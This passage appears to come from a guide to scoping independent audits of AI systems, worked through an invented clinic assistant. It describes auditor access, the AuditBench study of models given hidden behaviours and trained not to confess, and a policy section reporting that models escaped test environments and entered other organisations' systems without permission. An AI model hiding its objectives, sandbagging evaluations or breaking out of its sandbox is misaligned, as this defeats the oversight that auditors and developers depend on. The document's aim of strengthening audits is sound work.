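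The reviewer can also look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box tests, the auditor can only compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals, one example at a time. An auditor with white-box access can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics, although a better classifier might have succeeded.

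White-box access therefore supports stronger claims about worst cases and causes. It does not let the auditor fully explain a large model, which nobody could do when Casper and colleagues wrote. It also does not show whether nurses answer their alerts.

This is the riskiest access for a developer to grant, because a leak could give away the whole model. Setting up a secure environment also takes staff time. An auditor without this access can sometimes develop an attack on a model whose weights are public, then try it on the private model. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

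### Outside-the-box access

Outside-the-box access covers code, training data, documents, internal test results and conversations with staff. It lets the auditor judge how people built and tested the system, which querying can't show. It also helps the auditor decide where to look. If the clinics' records show that nobody tested the assistant in Spanish, the auditor can begin by testing it in Spanish.

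Reviewers can learn from even partial information. Cen and Alur note that when X published the structure of its recommendation algorithm without the trained weights, outsiders could see that half the posts it showed a user came from accounts the user did not follow. But they could not tell from the structure how the algorithm would rank a particular post.

Developers have several reasons to resist giving auditors access. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial product. Internal documents may embarrass the company or expose it to lawsuits, and every interview takes an engineer away from other work. Companies also worry that an auditor with several clients will carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors.

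For the clinics, the most worthwhile access to offer is probably the complaints file, the record of failed tests and an hour with the night nurses. These would expose few trade secrets, and they could reveal problems that the model's weights never would.

### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum an auditor needs, since no one can establish how the finished model behaves from development records alone. They also argue that auditors often do not need access to the whole development process, because a procedure tailored to every detail of one system would be hard to repeat on thousands of others.

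Casper and colleagues think that limiting an audit to black-box access can do harm. A weak audit may earn a system undeserved public trust and discourage further scrutiny. A developer who knows the test questions can also fix the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. They fear that early black-box audits will set the standard for later ones, and they cite Google's 2021 lobbying on the EU AI Act, in which the company said there would always be better methods than direct access to source code.

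The two papers disagree less than their titles and slogans suggest. Cen and Alur accept that some questions, such as those about developers' conduct, need more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues accept that black-box tests are useful and that some black-box attacks on language models are as good as white-box ones. Both would give the auditor more access when the question requires it. They differ over what to do by default, and the answer depends largely on the claim:

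| Claim about the clinics' assistant | Least access that could support it |
|---|---|
| It alerts a nurse to 99% of emergencies like those in the test | Black-box access to the whole system, including the nurse's screen |
| It passed on last month's real emergencies | Gray-box access to the logs and the patients' messages |
| The model recognises suicidal messages without help from the keyword filter | Gray-box access, with the filter switched off |
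| Even a determined attacker would struggle to make it approve a prescription | White-box access, for the strongest available attacks |
| The clinics reported every test they ran | Outside-the-box access to test records and staff |

Cen and Alur are persuasive about claims like the first, which concern a rate on a known kind of message. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument for the prescription claim, because attackers will look for the rare wording that works. An auditor with black-box access could still try to trick the assistant, but a failed attempt would be weaker evidence.

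### Experiments with different kinds of access

To test whether deeper access helps auditors find faults, researchers have planted a fault in a model and asked people to find it. In an exercise that Anthropic researchers published in March 2025, four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model trained to exploit flaws in how it was scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the test. *AuditBench* also cites a later exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed when tested.

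AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the search thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of the open model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

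The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, and a second AI model supplies a varied batch of texts to try. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other sets the first words of the model's reply.

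White-box tools were less useful. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the two groups with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool, which alters the model's activations to make it more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3%. With this tool, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

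The agent's skill mattered as much as its permissions. The raw-text tool did no better than ordinary chat without the second model to supply texts, because in two-thirds of the runs the agent never used the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this gap to narrow as agents improve, so the figures for an older model like Haiku 4.5 may understate what auditors could do with the same tools in late 2026.

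These results weaken the idea that white-box access automatically makes an audit better. They do not refute Casper and colleagues, whose case also rests on gradient-guided attacks, fine-tuning and access to training data, none of which the agent had. The most successful black-box tools also required permissions that a product may not offer. For example, an auditor who has only the clinics' app, like a patient using it, cannot dictate the first words of the assistant's reply.

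The exercises also differ from an ordinary product audit. Each AuditBench model had a planted fault, and the agent was not penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. The clinics' auditor does not know whether there is a fault to find, and nine false accusations would be a serious failure. The agent also did not have to measure how often anything happened, read a complaints file or check whether an alert reached a nurse. Owotogbe and colleagues note that failures can arise from the way a system's components interact, and an experiment on a model alone cannot detect those.

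### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (ALs) for outsiders who test whether a frontier model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Each level includes everything in the one before it. They treat information and time as separate parts of access, since a reviewer who has the model's weights but only two days to study them may learn very little.

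| Level | What the reviewer can do with the model | What the reviewer learns | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query several versions, read the model's written reasoning and switch safety filters off | System prompt, broad facts about training data, details of safeguards, and the company's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
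| AL2 | Fine-tune it, see output probabilities and see how the filters respond | How the company ran its tests and how it configures the model's tools | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Study activations and gradients, and inspect the filters directly | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

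The access levels describe only what the reviewer gets, and a reviewer with AL3 access could still do careless work. The AI Assurance Levels separately describe how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

Charnock and colleagues argue that AL2 is clearly within reach of frontier companies. When they wrote, they found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and no external evaluators who had run a white-box test of a closed model. The "employee-like access" that Anthropic began giving METR in October 2026 may go further, depending on what it includes in practice.

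A company need not grant the same level of access to everything. If it can't allow more time, it could provide output probabilities so that the reviewer needs fewer runs. Such substitutions have limits. A backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase, for example, is very hard to find through black-box tests, even for a reviewer who has read all the training data.

Stephen Casper is an author of this proposal, the 2024 paper and the AI Assurance Levels proposal, so the three are not independent support for deeper access. The AuditBench results are a useful check on them because they come from a different group of researchers.

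### What codes and laws require

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits signatories to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Appendix 3.4 treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. It also calls for training data, test sets and past results where they suit the risk and the method.

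Companies have often allowed much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week may be enough to run existing tests and find obvious faults, but it leaves little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

The code leaves open what counts as "appropriate". A company may follow accepted best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to these three standards. This is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others could read the code differently. Appendix 3 also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,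 a group of government-backed institutes. External validity means that test results also hold in real use. Nobody can repeat a test if the company has withdrawn the version that the first evaluator used, so reproducibility requires continued access to that version.

The clinics' assistant might count as a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. Cen and Alur explain that such a system needs a "conformity assessment" before it goes on the market and again after any substantial change. The assessment is done either by the provider itself or by a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to do this work, depending partly on whether official technical standards exist for the requirements. Cen and Alur wrote in 2024, so the clinics should check the current rules and deadlines before deciding which kind of assessment to prepare for. If a notified body does the work, the clinics will have to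 arrange its access.

The AI Evaluator Forum wrote its AEF-1 standard (2025) for contracts between developers and outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues write that it sets minimum conditions, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities where these are relevant. If customers can fine-tune a model, the evaluator should be able to as well. Brundage and colleagues write that under AEF-1, payment should not depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

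"Sufficient" access is almost as vague as "appropriate" access, but AEF-1 at least ties it to what the evaluator is measuring. If the clinics want a conclusion about real emergencies, access that excludes real messages is not sufficient.

Other laws restrict what auditors may see. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy law does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and that the EU's data protection law limits the handling of personal data to what is necessary and proportionate. The clinics could satisfy such a principle by giving the auditor a random sample of messages with names removed, as long as the sample is large enough for the test.

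### Protecting secrets without blocking the audit

Auditors in other fields routinely see secrets. Casper and colleagues mention the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. AI companies can choose from several similar arrangements:

| Arrangement | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On-site review | The auditor works at the company, on its equipment and under supervision | The company can see what the auditor looks at, and travel adds cost |
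| Clean room and clean team | A small group studies secret material in an isolated room or computer system and keeps it from colleagues with conflicting interests | The rest of the audit team has to trust the group's account |
| Controlled remote access | The auditor runs white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers | The interface may not allow the test the auditor needs |
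| Secure enclave | A sealed computing environment runs the test and hides each side's secrets from the other | The technology is hard to use on large systems |
| Redacted summary | Somebody removes the secrets before the auditor or the public reads a document | The missing passages may contain the problem |

Controlled remote access can let an auditor run any white-box test without being able to copy the model, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. In one version, the auditor develops a test on a mock model, and the company then runs it on the real one. Deciding which outputs are safe to release is difficult. Sharing a few of the weights may be harmless, but certain calculations based on the weights could let someone reconstruct them. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

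Enclaves also protect the auditor's secrets. If a company never sees the test questions, it cannot train its model to answer them. Google's double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the summer of 2026 used this approach. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had earlier tried enclaves on small systems not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still required everyone involved to be online at the same time.

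Redaction is safest after the auditor has read the original. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a shortened or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. The auditor should test such a summariser on documents with known problems, since a summary that omits every problem would look the same as a summary of documents with no problems.

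Ordinary security measures also help. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each reviewer needs, and a record of every file opened. They also recommend that the company appoint one person to handle the auditor's requests, which would save time for everyone else. Contracts and confidentiality agreements make auditors liable for leaks.

The clinics need only a small part of this. They could put a computer without an internet connection in a locked room, where two nurses from the audit team could read the messages. The nurses would take out a count of emergencies and missed alerts, without patients' names. If the supplier refuses to show the model's weights, the clinics can usually manage without them, since their main criterion concerns what the whole system does.

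### When access exists only on paper

Rate limits, which cap how many messages a user may send, can make even a contract's generous access nearly useless. Suppose the supplier allows the auditor 50 messages a day. The basic 299-message test would take six days, and the test of about 1,950 emergencies, which is less likely to reject a good assistant, would take 39. In 20 business days, the auditor could send only 1,000 messages. Brundage and colleagues include "permissive rate limits" in the minimum access that auditors need. The clinics' auditor can calculate the necessary limit before signing the contract.

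The test version may also differ from the one patients will use. The supplier might provide a newer model, or the clinics might connect the assistant to a test inbox that a technician watches all day. Even an honest company may change its model during a four-week review, as Charnock and colleagues warn. The auditor should record the version and settings at the start and compare them with the release version at the end. If anything that could affect the result has changed, the auditor needs time to repeat the relevant tests.

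Sometimes the auditor needs to test a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, to see what could happen if someone got past them. Testing with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary user is likely to encounter. Companies can make a model look less dangerous by reporting only the results with safeguards on, so the auditor should ask for both sets and label each one.

Time limits can make other permissions useless. If the clinics hand over 45,000 archived messages on a Thursday and expect a conclusion on Friday, the auditor has permission to read the archive but not enough time to do so. Permission to interview staff is also of little use if the only engineer who understands the alert software is on holiday. Brundage and colleagues say auditors need a reasonable schedule, prompt answers to follow-up questions, enough computing power and technical help from the company.

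Access to information can be nominal too. Charnock and colleagues describe how OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That was better than no information, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. A reviewer with the internal reports could have checked for contradictions and might have noticed a risk that neither side had tested.

A company's veto over publication can mislead the public, even though it does not limit what the auditor sees. Suppose ten companies commission audits and four of the audits go badly. If those four companies suppress the results, the public sees only the six that passed. A veto also gives an auditor who wants the work published a reason to soften the report. This can happen even if the company never uses its veto, and readers would have no way to tell.

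Companies have legitimate reasons to read a report before publication, since it might contain a patient's details, instructions for defeating a safeguard or a mistake. The clinics' contract could give them ten working days to correct facts and request the removal of confidential details, while leaving the conclusion to the auditor. An independent mediator can settle any dispute over whether a passage is confidential. The contract should also let the auditor disclose any access the clinics promised but withheld.

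## Fitting the four choices together in a written scope

By this stage the clinics have a criterion, an inventory of evidence, some idea of what the auditor may see and a preferred level of assurance. Different people probably made these choices at different times. The board wants a firm conclusion, the supplier allows 50 test messages a day, and the launch date leaves two days for the work. The auditor must check whether the choices fit together before agreeing to anything.

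### Write the sentence first

A cheap way to find out is to write the sentence the auditor hopes to sign at the end, and then test it:

1. Write the conclusion exactly as it would appear in the report, naming the system, its version and the threshold.
2. Ask whether two auditors would agree on what would make the sentence false. If not, the criteria need work.
3. For each part of the sentence, name the record or test that would support it. Check that it exists, or that someone can create it in time.
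4. Name the permission that each record or test requires, and the person who can grant it.
5. Compare the wording with the planned work. "In our opinion" promises much more than "nothing has come to our attention".
6. Change whatever does not fit and start again from step 2, because changing one choice can upset another.

The auditor should also draft the conclusion they would report if the assistant failed, and show it to the client. If the clinics would never let anyone sign "the assistant does not meet the 99% requirement", they want an endorsement rather than an audit, whatever method the auditor uses.

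Suppose the clinics ask for this sentence within two days:

> In our opinion, the assistant is safe for patients.

It fails at step 2, so the auditor replaces "safe" with the requirement to alert a nurse to 99% of emergencies. At step 3, the auditor needs at least 299 realistic emergencies, which two nurses happen to have written already. Step 4 is where the trouble starts. At 50 messages a day, the auditor can send only 100 in two days. If the assistant passes all 100, the auditor can rule out miss rates above about 3%, with the usual 5% chance of a wrong pass, but cannot rule out 2%. Two days also leave no time to check the alert log or compare the nurses' messages with real ones, so "in our opinion" fails at step 5. The sentence that survives is weaker:

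> Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that version 2.1 misses more than 3% of emergencies like those we tested.

A board that reads this weaker wording before the work starts may ask the supplier for 150 messages a day, which would allow all 299 tests in the same two days. The firmer wording would still require more time.

### When the choices do not fit

When the four choices don't fit together, the auditor can narrow the criteria, lower the assurance level, obtain access, create evidence, or decline the job. Each remedy works for only some mismatches.

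Whether black-box access can support high assurance depends on the claim. It can be enough for a miss rate, but no number of ordinary messages would justify the statement "in our opinion, no attacker can make the assistant approve a prescription". In the second case, the clinics can obtain white-box access from the supplier, or the auditor can narrow the claim to the attacks that specialists tried.

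When the criteria are broad and the auditor has two days, lowering the assurance level is easy but does not make a vague criterion clearer. Even with clear criteria, an auditor who must cover missed emergencies, wrong doses, stolen data and emotional dependence in two eight-hour days has only four hours for each. It is better to spend both days on the harm the board fears most and list the other three as exclusions.

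Even with good access, an auditor can't conclude whether the assistant passed if no threshold has been agreed. Suppose the clinics open every file and the auditor finds that the assistant catches 97% of emergencies. Nobody can tell whether that is enough, and anyone who sets the threshold now already knows the result. The board should set the threshold before the test, or ask for agreed-upon procedures and accept the figure without a conclusion. If the result is already out, the board can set a threshold for a second test with new messages.

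A system may also be too new to have operating records. Even limited assurance requires some evidence that the nurses' reviews happen. The auditor can instead restrict the conclusion to the design of the procedure and the result of a drill, and return after a release at one clinic has produced some records.

If the clinics still insist on the word "safe", refuse to show the complaints file and will not move the date, the auditor should decline the audit. The auditor then loses the fee, and the clinics may hire a less strict auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Until such terms exist, an auditor who declines can at least send the reasons to the board, which may not know what its managers refused to show.

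### What different combinations yield

The table lists eight combinations and the audit each one produces. The durations and teams for the clinics are rough estimates. The third audit takes weeks mainly because emergencies are rare. To find 299 emergencies in the archive, two nurses must each read about 29,900 messages, which takes about four working weeks at 200 messages an hour.

| Criterion and assurance level | Evidence and access | Duration and team | Methods | Strongest permissible conclusion |
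|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to 40 agreed messages; agreed-upon procedures | New tests; black-box | Half a day; one tester | Send the messages and count the alerts | "The assistant alerted a nurse to 39 of the 40 messages." |
| At most 3% of emergencies missed; limited | 100 new emergencies; black-box, including the nurse's screen | Two days; a tester and a nurse | Send each message once and ask staff about known faults | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe it misses more than 3% of emergencies like these." |
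| At most 1% missed; reasonable | At least 299 archived emergencies, logs and test records; gray-box and outside-the-box | Six to eight weeks; a lead auditor, a tester and two nurses | Read the archive, run the test, trace the alerts and check the version | "In our opinion, this version alerts a nurse to at least 99% of emergencies like those in the archive." |
| Skilled attackers cannot obtain a prescription in 20 working days; limited | Results of attacks; white-box | A month; two or three security specialists | Use gradients to search for inputs that work | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe a skilled attacker could do this in 20 days." |
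| The procedure for reviewing missed emergencies has a sound design; reasonable | The written procedure and a drill; outside-the-box | A week; one process auditor | Interview nurses and plant ten made-up misses | "In our opinion, the design of the procedure is suitable." |
| Nurses review every miss within a working day; reasonable | Six months of records and logs; gray-box and outside-the-box | Three weeks, after six months of use; a process auditor and a nurse | Match misses to reviews, and look for misses that nobody recorded | "In our opinion, the reviews took place as required from January to June, in all material respects." |
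| None yet; no assurance | Complaints, interviews and ordinary conversations; outside-the-box | A week; a researcher and a nurse | Look for any harm | "We found these problems." |
| A frontier developer follows its own release rules; AAL-2 | Internal tests, decision records and interviews; gray-box and outside-the-box | Several months; an accredited lead auditor and specialist subcontractors | Repeat a sample of tests, attack the safeguards and read release checklists | "We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its rules for this release." |

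The last row follows Brundage and colleagues' description of AAL-2. At AAL-1, they would accept a single evaluation organisation or a small team with lighter independence requirements.

### Drawing the boundary

Each conclusion about the clinics depends on what "the assistant" includes. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, which means judging the whole by one part. They warn that auditors can readily slip into examining what is easiest to read instead of what is most dangerous.

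The first error, which they call portfolio blindness, is to audit the most visible system or the one with the fewest problems. A frontier developer may have research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The clinics might offer their new app for audit while two sites still use last year's version on a website. The auditor should ask for a list of every version in use before agreeing which one to test.

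Configuration drift is a change in the system around the model, such as when somebody edits the model's instructions, loosens a filter, connects a new tool or sends some users' messages to a different model. If the supplier switches to a cheaper model at night, an auditor who tests at noon learns nothing about the assistant that patients use at 3 a.m. The scope therefore has to name the settings as well as the model.

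Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. Suppose one component alerts a nurse to every emergency, another hides repeated alerts about the same patient, and each passes its own test. If a patient writes about mild chest pain at noon and about collapsing at half past twelve, the nurse never sees the second alert. Conversely, strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe to use. In either case, the auditor has to test the assembled system under realistic conditions.

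The fourth error is to test security at the wrong boundary. A company may protect its public product well but leave its training systems or stored model weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. At the clinics, the patients' app might have excellent login security while an engineer keeps a copy of the message archive on a test server with a shared password. An auditor who starts from the app may miss this server, which they would find by starting from the archive and following every route to it.

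Brundage and colleagues' remedy is to treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis, including its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. This seems right for a company that might be secretly training something dangerous, but it would be excessive for a question about emergency alerts. The proposal does allow audits of single parts, as long as the auditor relates the conclusion to the rest of the company. It excludes companies that only use other people's models.

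For a smaller audit, a practical rule is to draw the boundary around everything that could make the claim false. For the 99% claim, that includes the app, the filter, the model, the alert software and the nurse's screen, but not the billing system. The auditor may not have access to all of these. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company using a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. The clinics' auditor can test the alerts without a model audit, but should state the assumption that the supplier has described its model honestly.

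### The White House accord

Governments and industry agreements sometimes make part of the scope before an auditor arrives. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
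2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The clause about hacking was a response to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had got out of test environments. In four of Anthropic's cases, the models had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

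Meta, one of the companies due for an audit, largely wrote the terms. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor and Politico, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated the draft. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

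The accord set no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", which safety advocates distinguish from enforceable (The News International, 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*). The accord leaves room for legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

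The six companies agreed to dates for their commitments when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. As Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of its board committee to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish.

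Under the accord, an auditor would have difficulty supporting the opinion "the company's controls are working". The company writes the standards for its own controls and need not have them in place until a month after it hires the auditor. The board committee may meet to review compliance before the auditor has anything to report. Neither the four layers nor the December commitments specify what evidence the auditor must examine, how much access the company must give or how certain the auditor must be of the conclusion.

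Even the subject matter is uncertain. The accord's third layer is an assessment of controls, but the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model is a continuing job for people who can test models, while assessing controls is closer to an ordinary process audit. A firm that signs a contract this month should find out which of the two it has agreed to do.

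### State laws and California's SB 53

Several states have begun to fill in what the accord leaves out. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* covers measures that Illinois, California and Virginia enacted in 2026. The coalition campaigns for such laws, and it helped word the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California bills.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, and sets rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing results. Developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it annually, so they will still write some of the audit criteria themselves.

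California began by regulating auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the bodies that would check developers' compliance. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

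California's SB 53, passed in 2025, instead relies on frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

Brundage and colleagues compared SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with their four categories of risk. They found that both laws fully cover information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, but leave out social effects such as emotional dependence. The EU's code of practice covers the first three fully and social effects in part. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 even if its product made many users emotionally dependent on it.

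Set side by side, these mandates and the earlier ones mostly settle one choice each:

| Mandate | What it requires | What it mainly settles |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A yearly calculation of impact ratios | Criteria, though without a pass mark |
| EU Digital Services Act | A yearly audit with reasonable assurance | Assurance level |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | "Appropriate" access and time for outside evaluators | Access, loosely |
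| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit, with rules on access, records and publication | Access and publication |
| California SB 53 | Companies disclose their risk management and the evidence for it | Evidence, under criteria that companies write |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for verification bodies and a register of auditors | Who may audit, with standards to follow |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study of licensing | Nothing yet |
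| White House accord | An external auditor by 31 December 2026 | That an audit of some kind takes place |

When a law fixes one of the four choices, the auditor still has to make the others with the client, and cannot change the fixed one to solve a problem elsewhere in the scope. For example, a Digital Services Act auditor who lacks evidence cannot make up for it by dropping to limited assurance.

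### How much to leave open

The loudest complaints about the accord come from people who sell audits. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, calls for rules for auditors, partly to protect those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Desai, whose firm would also benefit, describes how a narrow scope can mislead. A developer hires an evaluator to examine a few safeguards, and customers take the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. A developer may also push to narrow the scope after the evaluator finds a serious vulnerability.

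She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, published methods, and outside review of the auditors' own quality. These rules would keep out low-priced competitors, some incompetent and some perhaps just new. Still, the scenarios are realistic, and people who don't sell audits can worry about them too. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

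It can be reasonable to leave parts of a written scope flexible. Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a detailed list of required tests could be out of date within months. Ziosi describes the same difficulty for lawmakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. Zuckerberg defended the accord by saying that "this is a start" and that the whole industry could agree to it. Brundage and colleagues also want flexibility, but their reason is to prevent companies from confining auditors to tests the companies have already picked. They would let auditors choose their methods, define their own measurements and adjust the scope as problems emerge.

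These arguments support flexible methods, but they do not explain why the accord leaves independence undefined, because a conflict of interest remains the same problem as models change. Accountants settled most of the rules on independence long ago, and the signatories could have adopted them.

It also matters who can change the audit's terms. An auditor who can widen the scope can investigate signs of a problem, which a company could hide if it were allowed to narrow the scope. But auditors can also abuse their freedom by running up fees or changing the threshold until they get a result they like. The safest arrangement is probably to fix the thresholds in advance, let the auditor add work within a budget, and record any narrowing of the scope.

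### What the scope document contains

The auditor and the client should both sign the scope before testing starts. For the clinics' full audit of emergency alerts, it might read as follows:

| Item | The clinics' entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and users | The board will decide whether to release the assistant at all its clinics |
| Hoped-for conclusion | "In our opinion, version 2.1 alerts a nurse to at least 99% of emergencies like those in the archive, within two minutes" |
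| Conclusion if it fails | "In our opinion, version 2.1 does not meet this requirement" |
| Subject matter and version | The app, filter, model, alert software and nurse's screen, with a digital fingerprint of the files and a copy of the settings |
| Period | Archived messages from the past 12 months; tests from 1 to 26 February |
| Criteria | The board's written requirement, including its definition of an emergency |
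| Evidence and procedures | 299 archived emergencies, each sent once, with no misses allowed; a check of the alert log |
| Access | 150 test messages a day, the archive, the complaints file and two night nurses, with the name of the person who will provide each |
| Assurance level | Reasonable |
| Assumptions | The supplier's signed statement that it will not change the model during the tests |
| Exclusions | Wrong doses, data security, emotional dependence, and the older version still in use at two sites |
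| Team and conflicts | Names, qualifications, the fee, and any earlier work for the clinics or the supplier |
| Right to widen | The auditor may spend up to three extra days on any serious problem, inside or outside the criteria |
| Changes | Only the chair of the board and the lead auditor can change the scope, together and in writing |
| Missing access | The auditor will report anything the clinics promised and did not provide, and how it limits the conclusion |
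| Publication | The clinics have ten working days to correct facts, and the auditor decides the conclusion |

The written scope needs to give a reason for each exclusion so that someone can check it. For example, it might leave out wrong doses "because the assistant cannot give medical advice", which may be false. If the auditor then sees the assistant telling a patient to double a dose, the auditor can use the right to widen the scope and investigate for three days without asking permission. If the auditor needs more time and the board refuses to pay for it, the report should include both the problem and the refusal.

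The manager responsible for the launch date should not be able to change the scope alone. Suppose the assistant does badly on Spanish messages in the second week, and this manager suggests limiting the audit to English. That may be sensible if the clinics also release the assistant only in English. The chair and the lead auditor can agree to the change, but the report must still give the Spanish results and the date the scope changed.

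## Checking a system before a demo

A half-hour demo doesn't need a sixteen-line scope. In the invented case, the clinic group wants to show its assistant to 20 guests in January, before the full audit begins. A presenter will send the assistant 12 scripted messages, and the replies will appear on a large screen. One reviewer has one day to check whether the demo can go ahead.

### What a demo puts at risk

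At the demo, the assistant will answer 12 messages chosen by the clinics instead of 1,500 a day from strangers. No guest will rely on a reply for treatment, and nobody will go without care if the assistant misses the staged emergency.

The screen could still show a real patient's messages, or the assistant could change a live system, for example by cancelling a prescription. Either would do as much harm in a demo as after launch. A guest could also film a wrong answer and post it, but that would usually only embarrass the clinics. A reviewer with only two hours should therefore use them to check whether the demo could expose patient data or change live systems.

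The check resembles an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The clinics and the reviewer agree on five checks and a go or no-go rule for each, and the reviewer gives no opinion on whether the assistant is good. Calling this an audit would be misleading, because the reviewer may be a colleague of the people who built the assistant, and the word would suggest that someone independent had judged the evidence against a proper standard.

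### The five checks, in order

| Time | Criterion | Evidence and access | Procedure | Go only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 to 10:00 | No real patient data is present | The demo copy's database and message history, and the presenter's devices; gray-box | Count the records, compare their ID numbers with the live database, and look through the laptop and phone | The database holds the 40 invented patients and nobody else, and the devices show no patient data |
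| 10:00 to 12:00 | Nothing can write to live systems | The list of connections and passwords, and the live systems' logs; gray-box, with a technician | Remove the passwords, try to write to each system, and search its log | Every attempt fails and no log has a new entry |
| 13:00 to 14:30 | The scripted answers are correct | Replies, and an answer key written by a nurse; black-box | Send the 12 messages in order, five times, in the room the guests will use | All 60 replies match the key and arrive within ten seconds |
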